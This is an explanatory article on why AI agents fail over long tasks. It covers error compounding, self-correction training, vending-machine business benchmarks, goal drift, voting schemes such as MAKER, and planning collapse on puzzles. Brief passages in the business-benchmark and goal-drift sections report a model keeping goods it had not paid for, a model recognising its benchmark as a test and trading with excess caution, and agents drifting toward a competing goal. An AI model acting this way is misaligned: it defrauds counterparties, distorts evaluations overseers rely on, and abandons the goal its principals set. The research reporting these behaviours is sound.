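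The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which reason in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have made these models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see. Alternatively, they suggest, earlier turns may have less influence because the software removes the reasoning from them. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect, but that result is harder to interpret because the altered answers clashed with the steps the models had written.

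Forgetting earlier turns also helped. When the researchers let the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model see only its most recent turns, it performed better the fewer it could see. In the second model above, this means each error had less time to cause others. Forgetting works for a running sum because only the latest total matters, but an agent that forgot its last hundred actions would often lose something it needed.

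When told to recheck their totals, Gemma 3 models did better at first but then collapsed sooner because the extra checking filled their context windows. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved with the same instruction, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They searched for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because it never knew the right action, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

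### How far a model can go in one turn

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the rate of uncorrected errors that each length would imply if step errors were independent.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
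| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Best results without written reasoning | at most 6 | 1 in 27 |

Only the final sum counted, so a model lost nothing for errors it fixed along the way. The score alone doesn't show whether GPT-5 made very few mistakes (a lower *e*) or made more and caught nearly all of them (a higher *c*).

The researchers point out that a transformer could in theory add a long list of numbers in parallel, so later models might learn to do it without writing anything down. They therefore repeated the test with a different task, multiplying chains of 2 × 2 matrices. Theorists believe a fixed number of layers can't do this for chains of every length. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it the models again managed much longer chains.

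Sinha and colleagues consider success on such tasks necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. A real agent has many actions to choose from and often several good plans, and it can easily undo some of its mistakes, which their measure of error-free runs ignores. They also say their results describe the models of 2025 and could change with further training.

### Training a model to repair its work

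Asking a model to check its answer can make the answer worse. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They then told it there might be an error and asked it to try again, without saying whether its first answer was right. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

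The researchers first tried to teach correction by imitation, fine-tuning the model on examples in which a right answer followed a wrong one. At best, second attempts were 1.8 percentage points more accurate than first attempts. Some versions of the model learned to leave their answers almost unchanged. The training also used a fixed set of old mistakes, and as it went on, the model got better at correcting those but worse at correcting the mistakes it was currently making.

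Reinforcement learning lets a model practise correcting the mistakes it currently makes. Kumar and colleagues trained a model this way in two stages. The first stage rewarded correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that the model couldn't succeed just by improving its first attempts. The second stage rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for improving from one to the next.

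In one problem, the trained model had to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. It first calculated 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got 24, which gave the correct answer of 3.

Before training, the model's second attempts were 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first attempts. After training, they were 4.4 points more accurate, mostly because the model left more correct answers alone. It changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of all problems, down from 15.8%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. A system that corrected 14.5% of its errors at every step would have a horizon only 17% longer than one that corrected none.

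Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows now and then. If a model abandons a failing approach in one attempt out of 1,000, a batch of 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of containing an example to reward. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) studied this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It looked at four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Some models lacked these habits at first, but after a little fine-tuning to introduce them, reinforcement learning improved those models substantially.

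Checking and backtracking mattered most in Countdown, where a wrong total is easy to spot. They may help less in tasks where mistakes are harder to spot, and Gandhi and colleagues leave open which habits matter in programming or creative writing. Still, their result suggests how a sudden gain could arise. Two models might score similarly before reinforcement learning, but only the one that sometimes backtracks would improve much from it.

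Researchers now routinely count these habits. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) records whether each habit appears at least once in a response. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) classifies every reasoning step, and counts a step as backtracking only if the model changes course. A model can check ten correct steps and miss the wrong one, so neither count gives the catch rate *c*. To measure *c*, researchers also need to know where the errors were.

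### Running a business for a year

Mistakes in a business can cost money for months, and the owner has time to correct many of them. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job was simple, but performance often got worse over long runs.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compares five models by their average final balance. GPT-6 Astra came first with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor Opus 5 ($11,182) and Grok 4.7 ($10,537).

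Andon Labs found that the best models tended to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline seen in the original benchmark, and to get good prices from suppliers. But a model can stay on task for a year and still be a mediocre trader. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's result.

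The record score has risen by about $822 a month, in a nearly straight line. This is only weak evidence against a sudden jump in coherence, because the line includes only record-setting models and the final balance reflects many skills.

The balance also reflects behaviour that has little to do with coherence. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. In November 2026, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 had come only 12th. The model recalled details from the benchmark's paper and identified its task as a possible test. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. A low balance can therefore come from excessive caution as well as from losing track of the business.

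*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger business to run for 180 simulated days, with 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse, 1,372 products to choose from and 40,000 yuan to start with. It compared five models with a program that managed stock by fixed rules and finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan and beat the program in all three runs. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan and never beat it.

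In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the run (days 136 to 165) than early on (days 16 to 45). Shi and colleagues don't attribute the slowdown to worse decisions, because demand and stock levels had also changed.

One of their cases shows how an agent can fix an error without learning from it. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left in the warehouse. The software rejected the orders, and the agent sent the three units to one machine instead. Five days later, it placed the same four impossible orders and made the same repair. Both repairs would count as successes in a catch rate, although the cause of the error remained.

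In another run, Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times, including some that weren't selling. It ordered 80 more units of one product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. This resembles self-conditioning, since the agent may have been copying its own earlier orders. But Shi and colleagues offer these cases only as illustrations and didn't test what caused them.

Andon Labs has also begun having agents start real businesses. One version of the *Make Me a Million-Bench* page listed, among others, a same-day funeral programme printing business that had made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so such figures are still weak evidence of how well the agents keep going.

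### Drifting away from a goal

An agent can also drift gradually from its goal while carrying out each step competently. In Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents managed a simulated investment fund over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted further from their assigned goal when the task required them to adapt over a long period and other messages pushed them towards a competing goal. This seemed to happen partly because agents increasingly repeated patterns from earlier in the text as the context grew.

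Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. The agents had to maximise profit while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Drift was essentially the share of money invested in stocks that served the wrong goal, so it could return to zero if an agent corrected itself. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models stayed at or very close to zero.

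The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse over the next ten steps. Models that wrote out their reasoning usually resisted the drift better, but the thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal and then failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

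In the investment task, written reasoning didn't reliably protect a model from a bad history. This makes Sinha and colleagues' result for thinking models look less general, since those models all came from the Qwen3 family and only had to add numbers.

In a further test, the agents had to cut emissions first and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and ten steps of the second before a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others corrected only their new investments. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget.

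Some of the drift may have come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt said explicitly that the budget included stocks the agent already held. The models' results also differed considerably between runs. In a similar experiment with a hospital emergency room, the effect of a bad history depended heavily on the setting. All the models in these tests are older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer ones may resist drift better.

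### Has any system crossed a critical point?

None of these experiments shows a system crossing a critical point. The evidence that error repair improved is stronger, but only Kumar and colleagues measured a catch rate directly, and it was low. The gains in the other experiments could come from making fewer errors, repairing more of them, or both.

Researchers could look for a critical point by inserting one error into a copy of a run and comparing it with an untouched copy. If *m* were 0.5, the altered run would end up with about two extra errors on average, including the inserted one. If *m* were above 1, the expected difference would keep growing as the run got longer. Repeating the test with increasingly capable models would show whether *m* falls below 1.

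Sinha and colleagues' altered histories come close to such a test. Suppose that making 10% of the earlier answers wrong raised the error rate at turn 100 by 5 points. Each earlier error would have caused about half a new one, so *m* would be roughly 0.5. A rise of 10 points would put *m* at about 1. The researchers didn't use their data this way, but their results imply that *m* was above zero in the ordinary models and close to zero in the Qwen3 thinking models. That drop is an improvement in control fidelity, but it crossed a critical point only if *m* had been above 1 before.

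Menon and colleagues' investment test gives a stronger hint of a tipping point. Under the same instructions and similar pressure, Qwen3-235B stayed on its goal when it started from a clean history, but moved further away when it started from one in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. A system with a tipping point would behave like this, recovering from small deviations but drifting further after large ones. But the drifted history came from a single run, and the researchers followed the new models for only ten steps. They would need to start the same model from many different amounts of drift to find out whether there is a point beyond which it stops recovering.

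## How redundancy and voting make very long tasks possible

A system doesn't have to detect its own mistakes if several copies of it attempt every step and the majority decides. Voting can also reduce accuracy, and simple arithmetic shows exactly when it starts to help.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could compute reliably if every part of it sometimes failed. In his lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the basic part is the majority organ, which takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs whichever value occurs at least twice. Each organ gives the wrong output with probability ε.

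Errors accumulate if nothing corrects them. By von Neumann's formula, a one-bit memory with a 1% chance of flipping in each cycle has only a 57% chance of holding the right value after 100 cycles, little better than the 50% chance from a coin toss.

His remedy was to run three copies of a network and pass their results to a majority organ. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The organ itself may then fail, so its output is wrong with probability

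η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The table starts with copies that are wrong 20% of the time and repeats the procedure.

| Rounds of voting | Wrong if organs fail 8% of the time | Wrong if organs fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| many | 10.7% | 50% |

The critical point is ε = 1/6, or about 17%. Below it, the error settles at a stable level under 50%, which is only slightly above ε when ε is small. At or above it, the error drifts to 50%, so the output carries no information.

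The result holds only if errors are independent and the three inputs agree whenever nothing has gone wrong. Most organs in a real computation combine different inputs, and these organs add errors instead of removing them. Von Neumann's full construction therefore worked only for ε below 0.73%. It also roughly tripled the number of organs for each extra level of the network, so the reliable version of a network 20 levels deep would need about 3.5 billion organs. He called this impractical and proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines, with extra organs to restore agreement among them. A machine with a single output line can't be more reliable than its last organ, and the bundle removes this limit too.

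Later researchers found exact thresholds for components with any odd number of inputs, according to *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018). Gács (1986) writes that a machine made of unreliable parts must work massively in parallel and actively maintain its stored information, which otherwise decays.

### Voting until one answer leads

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its system, MAKER, divides a task into single steps and repeatedly asks a model for each step until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.

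Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and whenever it is wrong it gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because the wrong votes all go to one rival. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a mirror-image series that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image, whatever *w* is. The right answer therefore wins with probability

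*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

| Single answer is right | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 65% | 88% | 99.8% |

There is a critical point at *p* = 0.5. Above it, a big enough margin makes the right answer almost certain to win, but below it, a larger margin makes the right answer less likely to win. With *p* = 0.45 and *k* = 3, it wins only about 35% of the time. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the critical point is lower, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

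MAKER can tolerate an error rate of up to 50%, far more than von Neumann's design could, because ordinary software counts its votes and practically never miscounts. Von Neumann's limit would also have been 50% if his majority organs, the components that took the votes, had never failed.

For a task of *s* steps, the chance of getting every step right is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

The table applies this to a model with 99% step accuracy.

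| Margin *k* | Wrong decisions after voting | 50% horizon | Success on 1,048,575 steps | Votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 steps | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 6,794 steps | 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 673,000 steps | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million steps | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the margin by 1 makes the horizon about 99 times as long and adds about one more model call per step. The margin therefore needs to grow only as the logarithm of the task's length. For a target success rate *t*, the required margin is roughly ln(*s* / −ln *t*) / ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rounded up.

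Voting also makes success depend much more steeply on step accuracy. With *k* = 3, voting roughly cubes the error rate, so a 2.8-fold fall in step errors raises success from 10% to 90%. Without voting, the same rise requires a 22-fold fall. If the step error rate halves every year, the rise takes a year and a half with voting and four and a half years without it. On the million-step task with *k* = 3, success is 0.01% at 98% step accuracy, 34% at 99% and 88% at 99.5%.

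### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Single models tend to fail when the puzzle has more than five or six disks.

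Each call gave the model the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure to follow. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call.

The researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per step, but its higher price outweighed the savings from needing fewer votes. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 when its responses were short. At exactly that rate, a margin of 2 would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a margin of 3 would give 99.9%. The researchers used a margin of 3, and the system made all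 1,048,575 moves correctly in one full run.

MAKER also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or not in the required format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had become confused and kept repeating the same reasoning. They were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate.

Discarding long or badly formatted responses mainly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and occurred once in 1,000 steps, both votes should be wrong on about one step in a million. When Meyerson and colleagues counted long responses and let software repair bad formatting, they found many more such steps, because the model was making some of its mistakes repeatedly on the same steps.

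Step 10,241 needed the most voting, at 18 rounds. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the published examples of wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. One response put disk 13 at the start of the new list and another put it at the end, so the same misreading produced two different wrong answers. Splitting the wrong votes probably helped the right answer win.

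Before the full run, the researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. A sample of that size has a good chance of missing a problem that affects one step in 10,000, which would be about 100 steps in the full puzzle.

MAKER's success demonstrates control fidelity. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. They could also give the model each step separately, because the previous move and current position are enough to choose the next move. Each prompt therefore left out the earlier history, including any mistakes the model might have copied. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they chose it because it isolates the ability to execute a known plan.

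### Agents that fill one another's gaps

Agents can also help one another by checking how different parts of a task fit together. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models a task as a list of claims, each true or false. Some agents judge single claims, and others test small groups of claims. In this model, an agent may give no verdict, a test may time out, and a message may get lost, but any verdict that arrives is correct.

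In their example, agents check a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 mistakenly rewrites 2*k* + 2*j* as 2(*k* + *j* + 1). The agents approve steps 1 and 2 but give no verdict on steps 3 and 4. A test of steps 1 and 4 together passes, so step 4 is valid. A test of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are valid, the mistake must be in step 3. If the verdict on step 2 had also been missing, the failed test couldn't have shown whether the mistake was in step 2 or step 3. A pass is more informative than a failure because it shows that every claim in the group is valid.

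The simplest version uses tests that reveal only whether the number of true claims in a group is odd or even. Such a test can fill in one missing verdict if the verdicts on all the other claims in its group are known. Suppose each test covers six claims and each claim belongs to three tests. Let *E* be the share of claims on which the agents initially give no verdict, and *x* the probability that a claim's verdict is still missing when a test needs it.

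A test can fill in a claim only if the other five are known, which has probability (1 − *x*)^5. A claim can get help from two tests before it is used in the third. It stays missing only if it had no verdict at first and neither of those tests can help, so after one more round

*x*′ = *E*(1 − (1 − *x*)^5)²

This is a standard formula for error-correcting codes, which fill gaps in transmitted messages. Repeating it from *x* = *E* gives:

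| Rounds | *x* if *E* = 40% | *x* if *E* = 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% |
| 5 | 24% | 36% |
| 10 | 15% | 36% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 36% |
| many | 0% | 36% |

When *E* is below a critical point of about 43%, the tests eventually fill every gap. Just above that point, about a fifth of all claims stay unresolved, however many rounds the agents run. The final share of gaps therefore jumps from zero to a fifth, whereas the largest cluster of connected towns in percolation grows continuously from zero. If a team's agents improved slightly, leaving 42% of claims without a verdict instead of 45%, the team would go from never finishing to settling every claim.

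These figures assume a very large network with random connections and tests that always report. In a small network, a few claims can stay unresolved even well below the threshold. For example, if two missing claims belong to exactly the same tests, neither can help settle the other. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that well-placed extra tests can break up all such groups up to a chosen size. They also prove that silent agents, failed tests and lost messages have different effects, so a designer can't combine them into one failure rate.

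The theory assumes that agents fail independently and that an agent may give no verdict but never a false one. In practice, software tests can pass a faulty program, and language models often produce confident false statements. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik mention MAKER as a related case of cross-checking, but their threshold doesn't apply to MAKER's central problem of outvoting wrong answers.

### Mistakes that agents share

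Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes that most attempts make. Suppose that on one step in a million, some quirk of wording leads most attempts to the same wrong answer. A task of 1,048,575 steps then has only about a 35% chance of containing no such step, and increasing *k* makes the wrong answer more likely to win on any that occur. These steps are too rare to noticeably affect the model's average step accuracy, which could still be 99.9%.

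*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting system for business tasks such as checking invoices and reports 3.4 errors per million actions. The paper comes from a company, Lyzr, and is weak evidence that voting works outside puzzles. Its appendix derives the error rates from a formula that assumes independent errors. For 13 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, that formula gives about 1 error per million. The 3.4 figure is the target of Six Sigma, the industrial quality standard that gave the system its name.

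Patel and colleagues report how strongly agents' errors were correlated, where 0 means that the agents fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together. The correlation was 0.42 at first, 0.18 when they made the model's answers more random, and 0.08 when they used models from different families. Their formula for shared errors treats the correlation as the share of actions on which all agents succeed or fail together. The table shows the error rate this allows for 13 agents.

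| Correlation of errors | Errors per million actions | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 680,000 actions |
| 0.08 | 4,000 | 173 actions |
| 0.18 | 9,000 | 77 actions |
| 0.42 | 21,000 | 33 actions |
| single agent | 50,000 | 14 actions |

Even the lowest of the reported correlations could shorten the horizon almost 4,000-fold, and adding more agents would hardly help. By Patel and colleagues' formula, 13 agents could stay under 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation were below about 0.00005, although they say their system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99.

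MAKER's errors must have been far less correlated, or it would have been very unlikely to finish. Its steps were unusually uniform, and most were easy for the model. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or mixing different models to make errors more independent. Neither would help much if all the models had learned the same false claim from the same web pages.

### Tasks without clean steps

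The pieces of a task must also be small. A model with 99% step accuracy completes 1,000 steps without error only 0.004% of the time, so two attempts would almost never agree on the right answer. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece, so MAKER gives each model call only one step.

Software also has to recognise when two answers are the same. MAKER required an exact match, which works for a disk move but not for a paragraph of legal advice. Patel and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and group answers whose lists are similar. This method counts "$5M" and "$5,000,000" as the same answer, but it might also group two sentences that differ only by the word "not".

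Some steps are much harder than the average. In one of Patel and colleagues' cases, 13 agents had to find an exception in a software contract that removed the limit on liability for gross negligence. They found it by nine votes to four. If each agent has a 31% chance of being wrong, a majority of 13 is wrong about 7% of the time even if their errors are independent, so one such step would add more to the risk of failure than thousands of easy ones.

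Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test whether agents can divide a task themselves. In a preliminary experiment, some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95%. But multiplication has well-known methods for dividing the work. In a research project, choosing the steps may be the hardest part, and agents could easily agree on a bad plan.

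### The price of a vote

Voting works in principle whenever *p* is above 0.5, but it takes a very large number of votes when *p* is close to 0.5. The table shows how many votes are needed for a 95% chance of completing the million-step task in the worst case, where all wrong votes agree.

| Step accuracy | Margin *k* | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
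| 55% | 84 | 840 |

For a developer with a fixed budget, the threshold would therefore be well above 50%. Someone who could afford ten votes per step would need about 90% step accuracy. A cheaper model could lower this threshold without being more accurate, because the same money would buy more votes.

Agents can vote on a step at the same time, but they must still do the steps in order. Patel and colleagues estimate that running five agents at once takes about 47% longer than running one, because the system has to wait for the slowest. They also claim that five cheap models cost less than one expensive model. The saving depends on the task having steps the cheap models usually get right.

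Some checks require more than a few extra model calls. Five agents can draft the same email and vote on the best version, but they still have to send it to find out how the recipient will react. A chemist has to run a reaction to know whether it works, and if each attempt takes a week, four attempts at every step would make a long project impractical.

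## Planning ahead, and why accuracy collapses on longer puzzles

When trying something out takes a lot of time or effort, it helps to plan, which means working out the consequences of several possible actions before taking any of them. MAKER didn't have to plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy for its 20-disk puzzle. A system that has to find its own plan may never find a sequence of moves that works, or it may find one and then make a mistake carrying it out. Both failures get the same score if only complete solutions count.

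### How far ahead a search can look

Suppose a player has *b* possible moves at every turn. Looking *d* moves ahead then means considering *b*^*d* sequences. With three choices per turn, that is 3^5 = 243 sequences for five moves and 3^10 = 59,049 for ten. A system that can examine *B* sequences can therefore look ahead

*d* = log *B* / log *b*

moves.

| Sequences examined | 10 choices per turn | 3 choices | 1.5 choices |
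|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 moves | 6.3 moves | 17 moves |
| 1 million | 6 moves | 12.6 moves | 34 moves |
| 1 billion | 9 moves | 18.9 moves | 51 moves |

With three choices per turn, doubling the budget lets the system search only 0.63 of a move deeper. If the budget doubles every year, the system can search one move deeper about every 19 months. But the effect on a single puzzle can be sudden. Suppose the only solution takes 11 moves, and the system checks all shorter sequences first. It finds nothing if it can only get through the 59,049 sequences of ten moves, and it always succeeds once it can check all 177,147 sequences of 11. A system that tried 11-move sequences at random would improve more gradually, since trying 59,049 different ones would give it a one-in-three chance of finding the solution.

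Judging positions better can help far more than searching more sequences. With three choices per move, a system that searches a million sequences can look 12.6 moves ahead, but it can look 34 moves ahead if it can rule out half of the choices on average. If it knows which position to aim for after five moves, it can also split a ten-move puzzle into two five-move puzzles, which takes 486 sequences instead of 59,049. A modest gain in judgement could therefore bring many longer puzzles within reach at once.

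### Four puzzles and a collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, all of which can be made longer without changing the rules. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a single row must swap sides by sliding forward into the empty space or jumping over one piece of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

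The Apple researchers tested five models that reason in writing before they answer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek that don't reason first. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and any legal solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest.

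The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds' accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. The table shows the approximate size at which this happened for each puzzle and the number of different positions the puzzle has at that size.

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Shortest solution | Possible positions |
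|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 moves | at most 128 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 of each colour | 24 moves | 630 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 moves | 6,561 or 19,683 |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks | at least 30 moves | about 10^35 |

The size of the search can't explain this pattern. A program could list every position in River Crossing almost instantly, yet the models failed there first. They must have relied on something other than systematic search, such as familiar solution patterns. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

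Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. On small puzzles, Claude tended to find correct solutions early in its written reasoning and then explore wrong ones. It found correct solutions later on medium puzzles and never found them on the largest.

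### How much of the collapse compounding explains

The Tower of Hanoi with *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. If a model gets each move right with probability *p* and errors are independent, it solves the whole puzzle with probability *p*^(2^*D* − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
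| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0% | 13% |

A system that gets 1% of its moves wrong, regardless of puzzle size, will usually solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks but almost never one with nine. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. Cutting the error rate tenfold moves the collapse up by only about 3.3 disks. A collapse in accuracy plotted against the number of disks therefore doesn't prove a limit on reasoning.

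By the same arithmetic, the other puzzles seem to need a different explanation. For success to fall to 10%, accuracy per move would have to be 99.1% on an eight-disk tower, 91% in Checker Jumping with four pieces of each colour, and 81% in River Crossing with three pairs. Errors would be about 20 times as common per move in River Crossing as in the Tower of Hanoi. A simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, but a legal move in the other two puzzles can lead to a dead end or back to where the player started, so models may well be failing to find a plan.

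But the model could also be misapplying the rules. In one published example with only two pairs, Claude considered sending both actors across first. This is safe because both agents stay behind, but Claude took it for a problem, which Shojaee and colleagues mark as a false alarm. A model that wrongly rejects good moves can fail to find a plan even when its search is large enough. That would be a failure of control fidelity, and accuracy on whole puzzles can't separate it from poor planning.

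A constant error rate doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi perfectly either. On eight disks, Claude's first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. An average of 50 would mean an error on about 2% of moves, which predicts 53% success on five disks, but Claude was nearly perfect there. On ten disks its first error came later, at around move 100, but on twelve it sometimes came before move 50. Errors must have depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves so far.

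Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer one explanation. At each step of a task like this, a model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from a long text full of similar ones. They propose that slightly misdirected attention adds up as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy on a task of length *c* has two adjustable parameters: *r*, the amount of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of plausible wrong answers. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

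accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

The table compares this with independent errors, with both set to give 50% success at 100 moves.

| Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster, which is closer to what Claude did. Each additional disk doubles the number of moves, so adding only two disks cuts accuracy from 94% to 16%.

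Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, a model had to write the first *c* moves for ten disks. They numbered the disks at random, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and told the model to choose which disk to move by writing the move's number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed on longer lists. The formula fitted it well, but *p*^*n* did not fit their data.

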